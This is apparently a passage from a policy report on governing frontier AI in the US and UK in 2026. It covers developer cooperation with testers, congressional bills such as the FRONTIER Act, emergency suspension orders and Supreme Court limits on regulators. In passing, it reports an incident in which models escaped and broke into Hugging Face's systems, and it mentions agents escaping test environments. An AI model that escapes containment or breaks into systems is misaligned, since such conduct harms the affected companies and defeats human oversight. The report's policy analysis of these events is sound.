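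Newer cases are equally hard to interpret. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in late September 2026, but blocked customers in the European Economic Area until 2 December, according to WinFuture's *ChatGPT Dots* (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta launched its rival agent in the United States first. In December, Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026) noted that neither Muse nor Anthropic's Claude Duet had reached European consumers. The AI Act could be one reason for the delays, but so could data protection law, competition law or a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's decision to launch in Europe after about two months suggests that it found the market worth the effort.

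A late product launch is different from a refusal to help testers. The most relevant case of developers' cooperation with testers involves ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AISI, which has no powers, had helped to test the safeguards on Mythos 5's public version before launch. The contrast fits the idea that developers prefer testers who cannot punish them. ENISA cannot fine a developer under the AI Act, but it supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and a cautious company might not distinguish between the two. However, the delay may have had little to do with European law, because Washington was also restricting who could use Mythos 5 that June and had its own plans for choosing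 early partners.

### Developers that ask for oversight

By September 2026 the heads of several developers were calling for outside checks on their own industry. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, sets out the proposals:

- OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development teams.
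- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that they could verify whether a company kept its safety commitments.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them.
- Musk suggested that developers, including some in China, test one another's models before release.

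The proposals differ greatly in force. Musk's would depend on rivals' consent, while a body with the financial authority's powers would effectively be a supervisor. OpenAI's position counts most against the view that compulsion must destroy cooperation, because the company is asking Congress to compel it.

Some scepticism about these statements is reasonable. Supporting a bill commits a company to little until the bill becomes law, and a large company may find new rules easier to bear than a small rival would. The companies also made the statements during weeks when they were under pressure over the summer's incidents. Still, a company that has publicly asked for evaluators would find it embarrassing to obstruct them.

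Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants a requirement to fix the faults testers find and clarity about who is responsible for fixing them. The developers' proposals are more specific about who should inspect a company than about who could overrule its decisions.

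### A country with few frontier developers

Britain would find it harder than the United States to enforce its powers, because a developer could respond to a British law by withdrawing from the British market. The model above left out this option. In the last row of the table, volunteering costs the developer 10 and hiding costs it 15. If leaving Britain would cost it less than 10 in lost business, it will leave, and raising the penalty for concealment would not change that decision.

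The Tony Blair Institute similarly argued in 2024 that fines have limited effect on companies' behaviour and that Britain could hardly block a release worldwide on its own. A rule that only keeps a model off the British market does little for safety, since an attacker abroad can still use the model against a British hospital. The institute also warned that a developer may resist giving one government deep access because others would then ask for the same.

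Developers also have to consider what the US government wants. In June, OpenAI limited its restricted release of GPT-5.6 to partners in the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). If a British statute had required access in September, when the White House wanted new models kept from AISI, developers could not have satisfied both governments. They would probably have refused Britain, because American officials had shown in June that they could get a model switched off worldwide.

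Britain does have some leverage, though. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so British courts can reach some of the relevant staff and records. British data protection law already allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, yet GovAI found no delay in British access to the highest-ranked model at any point up to May 2026. Companies evidently thought British customers were worth some legal risk.

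A state with modest market power can also make cooperation more valuable, which raises *b* in the model. AISI can offer developers skilled testers and knowledge from the intelligence agencies that they cannot buy. Britain could also give developers more to lose by leaving if it asked for the same basic package of access as the EU. A developer could meet both demands with one set of preparations, and would have to give up both markets to avoid them.

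### Keeping powers and cooperation

A law could combine compulsion with voluntary cooperation by requiring a fixed minimum from developers and protecting whatever they offer beyond it. Developers might have to give the institute access to each new frontier model, with its filters off, for a set period before release. They might also have to notify it of powerful models in internal use, preserve logs and promptly report serious incidents. Because every developer would have the same duties, none would fall behind a rival by complying. Officials would also be more likely to find a flaw that a developer had not disclosed.

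Clear procedures would help preserve cooperation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an EU regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how developers must provide access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts and how it protects confidential information. A company that knows what an inspector will ask for can prepare it in advance and has less reason to have a lawyer examine every email.

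For information beyond the minimum, the law could bar officials from fining a developer over a flaw that it reported promptly and then fixed. If this lowered *p* from 20% to 5%, volunteering would be worth 5 to the developer even without a penalty for concealment. The protection would need exceptions for deliberate breaches and serious harm. Officials would also have to remain free to act on facts they found independently. Otherwise, a company could gain immunity by reporting everything just before an inspection.

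Such protection could not remove every reason for a developer to stay silent. After a bad test, a delayed launch may cost a frontier developer more than a fine would. Even if an authority promised not to fine a company for admitting that its model helps people make weapons, it could not sensibly promise to let the launch go ahead.

Confidentiality duties would address a different fear, that rivals will learn a company's methods. Officials could face prosecution for leaks, as bank supervisors do, with exceptions for urgent public warnings and for sharing evidence with other regulators. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a reason to let someone outside the supervisor see the files too. For example, a small parliamentary committee with security clearance could check whether the supervisor was acting on what it knew.

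Anonymous reporting might work better for businesses that use agents than for developers of frontier models. Thousands of shops could report strange behaviour without revealing who they were, much as pilots do. In the refund example, the shop was losing money on every late order and would have been glad to report it. The bank was losing nothing and might not have noticed, so officials would still need the power to demand its half of the record.

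## What would the bills in the US Congress give a federal AI office?

None of the frontier AI bills that members of Congress drafted in 2026 had become law by early December. The mildest would establish CAISI in law but leave it with no power over developers. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act, would give other federal officials, but not CAISI, the power to demand incident reports, seek fines and suspend a dangerous model.

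### A statute for CAISI, without powers

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keep it inside NIST and have it test models under voluntary agreements. It expressly denies the center "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

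The bill would still protect the centre from some of what happened to it in 2026. The Commerce secretary could not simply close it during the five years before the law expired. Its director could publish evaluations, send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and exchange information and staff with institutes in friendly countries. But the secretary would still appoint the director, and the White House could ask developers to keep new models from AISI, as it reportedly did in September.

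Developers would gain the kind of protection that companies already have under NIST's cyber programme. No federal, state, local or tribal government could regulate a developer's activity using what the developer told the centre about it. If CAISI learned from a developer's confidential records that the developer's model could disable a hospital's network, officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department who wanted to restrict the model might have to establish that fact from another source.

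The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's maximum for 2026, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, which would have slightly exceeded AISI's budget. He withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported, because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill would also let the centre pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president, while everyone else would be on ordinary federal pay. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too.

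In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, sponsored a similar bill, S. 3952, with Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, as co-sponsor. The bill would also write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under either bill, CAISI would stay on the bottom rung of the ladder of powers.

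### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI proposed a bigger role for CAISI on 2 June in a blueprint called "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision in a commentary with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology.

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

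Khan argues that the "mandatory" test is close to advisory, because a developer that disagrees with CAISI can still launch. Publicity and lawsuits might make it hesitate, but neither would undo a catastrophe. The deadline weakens the test further, because developers get automatic permission to launch if CAISI misses it, which is most likely when CAISI is busiest. On 22 September, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. An understaffed CAISI might have finished testing one and had to let the other two launch before their tests were done. Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead.

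Under OpenAI's design, no single government office could censor a release, an advantage that Khan acknowledges. The design would also improve on voluntary access, because CAISI would see every model above the threshold and the public would learn what it found.

The law a company lobbies for may differ from the plan it publishes. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a plan under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. But in October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

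### From CAISI to a new under secretary

In early June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the draft, developers would have reported accidents to CAISI, which would have licensed private organisations to audit the developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Of these proposals, the draft came closest to making CAISI a regulator.

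The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft. On 23 July they introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which went to two House committees, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The bill does not mention CAISI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the auditors. If Congress also passed Obernolte's other bill, CAISI would test models with their developers' consent, while a separate official in the same department regulated those developers.

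The FRONTIER Act would apply to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the same threshold as in Korea's decree. Developers would have more duties as they grew:

- Every developer of such a model would have to publish a safety report on each new release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework. It would pay for an outside audit every year and regularly tell the Under Secretary about risks from models it used internally.
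- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and report at least every six months.

These thresholds leave some gaps. A laboratory with nothing to sell would stay in the lowest group however much it spent. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation, the law might not cover some dangerous models.

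The incident rule is one of the bill's strengths. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the June draft allowed 15 days for a report and that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. One of these three is "loss of control" of a model, which would probably have covered the escape in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. However, the bill does not define the phrase, and definitions can take years. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

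### What officials could do about a bad report

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have much better access to developers than officials would. A very large developer would have to give its verifier access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The Under Secretary could read the verifier's full report and order an extra assessment, but the Act gives officials no express right to test the model themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues instead that the government should check developers first and hand the work to approved private firms once a market for it exists.

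If a verifier found that a developer's monitoring software missed half of its agents' actions, it would recommend a repair. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The developer would then have to send the Under Secretary the verifier's opinion and a summary of the findings. If the repair was inadequate, the Under Secretary could not order a better one. The Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million a day for each violation if the developer had violated its own framework or a reporting duty. Otherwise, officials could act only once the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

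The standard for "adequate" precautions is also odd, because it could allow a level of risk that regulators would not accept in an aircraft. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On the simplest reading, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion.

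### Emergency orders

In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on an export-control letter to restrict Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an explicit power to suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The procedure would be as follows:

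1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, and it lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order and show that the evidence supports it.
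4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was wilful. The Secretary could also limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access. In June, such an order could have covered only the kinds of request for which the safeguard was weak, instead of covering every foreigner. Orders could also apply before a model's release, while the developer was training it or using it internally.

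This answers many, but not all, of the complaints about the June letter. The Secretary would run the hearing or choose the officer who did, and could overrule the Under Secretary. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose six weeks of sales before a judge saw the evidence.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That probably would not have prevented the June letter, which Lutnick justified by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future secretary could argue that this is a different reason for restricting a model and keep using export controls.

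On 19 November, Trahan proposed revisions that would create an Office of AI Security with the power to issue corrective orders, and would guarantee access for evaluators. The office could require the developer with the faulty monitoring software to repair it by a set date. Officials would have something like the graduated sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, and would no longer have to choose between a lawsuit over paperwork and an emergency order.

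### State laws

The fiercest dispute over these bills is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors fixed the preemption.

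The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws. It would preempt requirements for developers on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting where these concern catastrophic risks. The affected laws include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Capitol Releases reported that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. But the new bill drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

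The FRONTIER Act would let states act even when the federal office does not. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and could sue for the same $1 million daily penalties. If a president told the Commerce Department to be lenient with a favoured company, California could still sue that company. However, states could not issue emergency orders, and they would have to enforce the federal duties instead of writing stricter ones.

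The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal regulation, because it would override the state laws as soon as it took effect but give existing large developers a year to publish their frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would not need to hire one until a year after the first suitable licence was issued. Independent verification might not begin for 18 months or more. Khan warned of a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, with state laws gone before the federal system was working. Trahan's November revisions would preserve stronger state laws, which would greatly reduce the damage if the new office started late or had a weak leader.

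### Other routes to compulsion

The Hugging Face incident also prompted a simpler proposal, a "kill switch" bill that House members unveiled in July. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). The Department of Homeland Security would issue the orders. This power can work quickly, but only if officials know which model to stop, so it would be most useful alongside a duty to report incidents.

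In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, was seeking new language on containing models and a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

The American AI Security Act followed on 18 September. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), it would add a mandatory requirement in a field that the June executive order left voluntary. On the same day as Trahan's revisions, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its legal force will depend on how the sponsors draft the bill.

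Cantwell's October principles would give a larger role to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which would set safety standards for frontier models, including on loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards, and developers would have to report safety incidents. An aide told Roll Call that enforcement was still undecided but could include civil or criminal penalties. This role would be a sharp break with NIST's history as a non-regulatory agency, even if another body imposed the penalties.

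| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would hold the powers | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved by the House Science Committee in June | CAISI, in NIST | Ask for information |
| S. 3952 | Introduced | CAISI, in NIST | Ask for information |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A company's proposal | CAISI | Compel access before release, but not halt it |
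| Great American AI Act | Draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier provisions | CAISI, with licensed auditors | Compel information; penalise |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July and referred to two House committees | Under Secretary, Commerce Secretary and courts | Compel information; make rules; suspend; penalise. Access mainly through private verifiers |
| Trahan's revisions | Proposed on 19 November | Office of AI Security | Add corrective orders and guaranteed evaluator access |
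| "Kill switch" bill | Unveiled in July | Department of Homeland Security | Suspend or halt |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in September | Not settled by the voluntary order it would depart from | At least one mandatory requirement |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, published on 19 November | Depends on the bill's text | Depends on the bill's text |
| Cantwell's principles | Principles without legislative text | NIST, other agencies and outside testers | Make rules; compel access and information; penalties undecided |

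### One developer at a time

The main bills cover companies that build models, so they would do little about failures between agents. In the refund example, the developers of the three models might all have to publish frameworks under the FRONTIER Act. The bank and the shop would have no duties unless they trained frontier models themselves. The shop paid out £8 million (about $11 million), which is roughly 1% of the bill's threshold for catastrophic damage. The bill also excludes harm involving a model and other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to it. The developers could argue that the bank's one-hour rule was to blame.

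A much larger failure could meet the threshold. If agents built on one model made the same mistake at thousands of banks and caused $2 billion in losses, officials might treat it as a single incident. The Secretary could then suspend the model's use in payments without suspending its other uses. But the bill would not give the Under Secretary the banks' logs or a way to detect the shared weakness beforehand.

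The FRONTIER Act would let states regulate businesses that use or deploy AI, as long as the states imposed no duties on how developers build their models. A state could require shops to keep logs of their AI agents, or banks to check for pending refunds. But if state regulation remained the main approach, each of the 50 states might set different rules for agents that trade in all of them, and no federal office would see the whole market.

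### The case against these laws

Some critics doubt that Congress can yet write a useful law. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI can improve itself without people, and Khan argues that a duty to monitor either cannot bind anyone until the measurements exist. If developers help design the measurements, as OpenAI proposes, they will influence what counts as dangerous. These problems give Congress good reason to start with simpler duties, such as reporting an AI system's escape or preserving logs, but little reason to delay them.

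Cost is a more common objection from industry. Industry critics of the June draft complained about its audits and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner. OpenAI or Google can afford a permanent team of verifiers, but a smaller rival would face its first large compliance costs just as it began to catch up, which could protect the incumbents. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds reduce this problem, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can probably afford an auditor.

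Opponents of a strong federal office also have reason to fear how a president might use it. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and decide alone on emergency orders, so the favouritism that Conner feared under the unpublished framework could arise here too. The hearings, published final orders and reports to Congress could not prevent favouritism, but they would make it harder to hide than it was in June. Even without the act, a president can already restrict models through export law, with fewer safeguards.

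A weak law also has drawbacks for people who want strict regulation. Congress may not return to the subject for years after passing one, and if the law overrides stronger state rules, the public could end up less protected than before. Hashim makes this argument against Anthropic's draft. It applies less to Obernolte's CAISI bill, which leaves state laws in place.

### After January

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Review Office lapsed this way in the previous Congress. Democrats will have majorities in the new Congress, so they will choose committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Trahan will be in the majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received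 the FRONTIER Act.

That improves the prospects for government testing, corrective orders and a bigger budget for CAISI. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats will need either votes from many Republicans or the president's agreement.

That agreement may require Congress to preempt state laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has said that a federal standard would need to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", though he also wants a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. Trahan's November revisions would preserve many of the state laws that Republicans and developers most want to replace. The revisions therefore make the bill a better law for a federal supervisor to work under, but probably harder to pass. CSIS's *Toward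 a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed by June 2026, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

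## How independent and powerful can a US AI regulator lawfully be?

Congress can give an AI regulator strong powers or stop the president from firing its head at will, but since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 it probably cannot do both. Other rulings by the Court limit how a regulator may use its powers, but a carefully drafted statute can deal with most of those limits.

### The president's power to fire regulators

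The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let a president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

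On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, and that officials who use that power act for the president, who must be able to dismiss them for any reason. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court. An AI supervisor that made rules, issued corrective orders or sought fines would be using the same power.

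The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from at-will removal because their work supposedly resembled that of legislators and judges. Congress had relied on that decision to create dozens of independent agencies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that Congress made these agencies independent partly so that nobody could turn them "against political enemies" or use them to favour allies. She expected the president to gain control of the regulators of nuclear power and consumer products, among others.

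If Congress now created an AI commission on the FTC's old model, a court would probably strike down the limit on firing commissioners but leave the commission's powers in place. The Supreme Court has done this in similar cases, although the law firm Paul Weiss notes that *Slaughter* did not settle the point. The president would then control powers that Congress had meant for an independent body. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warned that Congress would struggle to take such powers back because the president could veto the attempt. Congress might prevent this by stating in the act that the commission loses its powers to issue orders and fines if a court strikes down the limit on firing commissioners.

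The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it would give its powers to Commerce Department officials whom the president can already fire. But its enforcement might change sharply after each election. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts more volatile policy at the agencies that have lost their protection.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

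In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He cited allegations, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, five Supreme Court justices let her stay while her lawsuit continued. They held that Trump should have explained the evidence and given her a chance to respond. He can try again if he follows that procedure, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

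The majority also held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from being fired without cause. It relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and largely kept outside the president's control. Roberts wrote that the founders knew how much damage even a suspicion of political interference with money could do.

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein objects in *The Constitution Is Not a Suicide Pact* that those banks had nothing like the modern Fed's functions. The law professor Steve Vladeck argued before the ruling that if monetary policy is too important for politics, people could say the same about other agencies' work. Supporters of an independent AI supervisor could make the same argument, since a flaw that made AI agents fail at thousands of banks might do as much harm as a bad interest rate decision.

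However, the majority relied on history as well as importance. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for a founding-era precedent before it allows another exception. It is hard to think of such a precedent for AI.

Congress could not easily solve this by putting an AI supervisor inside the Fed. In a footnote, the majority declined to endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The power to inspect AI developers would probably fall into that category. The Fed can still use its existing powers over the banks it supervises, but Jones Day (2026) notes that important questions remain about how much executive power it may use while its governors have this protection.

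### An independent office that only tests

Congress can more easily protect the independence of a body that investigates and reports but gives no orders. In *Slaughter*, the majority contrasted executive power with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress do its own work. It said that Congress may create independent agencies for that purpose. One model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The president cannot fire its head, who serves a 15-year term, but under a 1986 Supreme Court ruling the head cannot carry out laws.

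An AI testing office set up this way could evaluate AI models, publish the results and brief congressional committees. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing, but the White House could not give this office such an order. Congress might also let the office demand information from developers, since congressional committees can already do so. The office could not fine anyone or order a fix, and it would need help from the president's intelligence agencies for tests that depend on classified knowledge.

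The office would probably have to be outside the executive branch. The Chemical Safety Board, an executive agency, investigates industrial accidents and cannot fine companies, but Sotomayor still listed it among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

### A suspended refund agent

An office that gives orders faces further limits. Suppose Congress creates an AI office in the Commerce Department and lets it suspend "any AI model that poses an unreasonable risk of serious financial harm". A company that disobeys faces a penalty of $1 million a day.

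A developer sells a refund agent to 1,000 online shops. Customers discover that it will refund any receipt in an odd format, even a fake one, and several shops complain. The office investigates and orders the developer to suspend the agent within 24 hours. The developer suspends it five days late, so the office seeks $5 million.

#### Getting the evidence

The office first seeks the developer's logs. Courts usually enforce an agency's written demand for records if the records are relevant and the demand is not too vague. The developer must have a chance to ask a judge to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing.

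Inspectors would normally need a warrant to enter the developer's offices without its consent. In 1978 the Supreme Court sided with Bill Barlow, an Idaho business owner who had turned away a federal safety inspector for not having one. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but AI has no comparable history of inspection. The office would not need proof of wrongdoing to get a warrant. A judge can issue one based on specific complaints, or because the office chose the company under a neutral plan. The judge can do this without telling the developer, so the visit can still be a surprise.

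The office then hires a private laboratory to test the agent, which it may do as long as officials make the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private company estimates the cost of a phone subsidy programme and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides what phone companies must pay.

A laboratory that could suspend the agent by itself would have a weaker legal position. Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal for AI on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the authority probably could not expel a firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had reviewed the decision. If Congress created a similar body for AI, a government agency would probably have to review its harshest sanctions before they took effect.

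#### Defending the order

The developer argues in court that the act covers only AI models, and that its model works properly but the payment software around it is flawed. Between 1984 and 2024, a court would have accepted the office's reading of an unclear law if that reading was reasonable. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the law means, so the office could lose even if its reading is reasonable.

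Congress could prevent this by defining "AI model" to include the software through which a model acts. It could also expressly let the office define the term, and judges would then mainly check that the office had stayed within its authority. Judges still defer to agencies on many technical questions, as the Supreme Court told them to do in a 2025 case about a railway's environmental review. The developer would therefore find it harder to persuade a court that the flaw did not exist.

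Next, the developer argues that the power to shut down a product used by 1,000 shops is too important for Congress to have granted in vague language. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied this doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old clean-air provision to shift electricity generation away from coal.

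The argument fails here because the act explicitly grants the power to suspend. It would probably succeed if NIST tried to suspend a model under its general power to take "necessary and appropriate" actions. Presidents face similar limits. In February 2026 the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise Trump's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. A developer that received another export order like June's would probably cite that case.

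The developer also argues that "unreasonable risk" is so open-ended that Congress has handed over its lawmaking power. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Court has accepted very broad principles and has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. It kept this lenient test in *Consumers' Research*, so the office would probably win.

But that vote was 6–3, and in *Slaughter* Gorsuch urged the Court to enforce the limit more strictly now that presidents control the agencies that hold these powers. Congress could make the office safer from legal challenge by setting the main thresholds in the act, such as how large a loss counts as serious.

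The suspension can take effect before these arguments finish. In 1981 the Court allowed federal officials to halt dangerous mining immediately, as long as the mine's operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The same reasoning should apply to an agent paying out thousands of fake claims.

#### Collecting the fine

The $5 million penalty would take longer because of *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The SEC had fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they had a right to a jury in federal court.

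The law is less clear on when the right to a jury trial applies to penalties for other offences. A 1977 ruling lets the federal workplace safety agency impose fines without a jury. In 2025 appeals courts disagreed about whether the FCC could fine phone companies without one, and the Supreme Court took up the dispute in 2026. The AI office could avoid the question by having the Justice Department sue the developer, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. A jury would then decide whether the developer had disobeyed, and the judge would set the penalty.

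A lawsuit could easily take more than a year, so the threat of a fine would put less pressure on the developer to act quickly. The president could also tell the Justice Department to drop the case. The suspension does not need a jury, because American law generally reserves juries for claims for money and leaves orders to stop doing something to judges.

#### Warning the shops

Finally, the office wants the developer to tell its customers that the agent may accept fake receipts. Courts usually let the government make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. But if the office made the developer announce that its agent was "a danger to the economy", the developer could object that the government was forcing it to voice an opinion.

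Free speech law can also limit what companies must report to officials. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws on free speech grounds. One required social media companies to report how they deal with hate speech and disinformation, and the other required online services to assess whether they might expose children to harmful material. An AI supervisor would therefore face the least legal risk when it demanded logs, test results and dates. Developers could more plausibly challenge a duty to publish their own judgements about catastrophic risk, and several of the bills in Congress might impose such a duty.

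The office can avoid the problem by publishing its own opinion of the agent. It would probably find it easier to suspend software that moves money than to suspend a chatbot for what it writes.

### Substitutes for protection from firing

In this case, if the developer's chief executive complained to the White House, the president could immediately tell the head of the AI office to withdraw the order, and could fire her if she refused. Congress cannot forbid this, but it can make interference slower and easier to see.

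Fixed funding would protect the office from annual budget fights, but it would not help if the head of the office refused to take the money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement that lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, asked the Fed for nothing for the next quarter.

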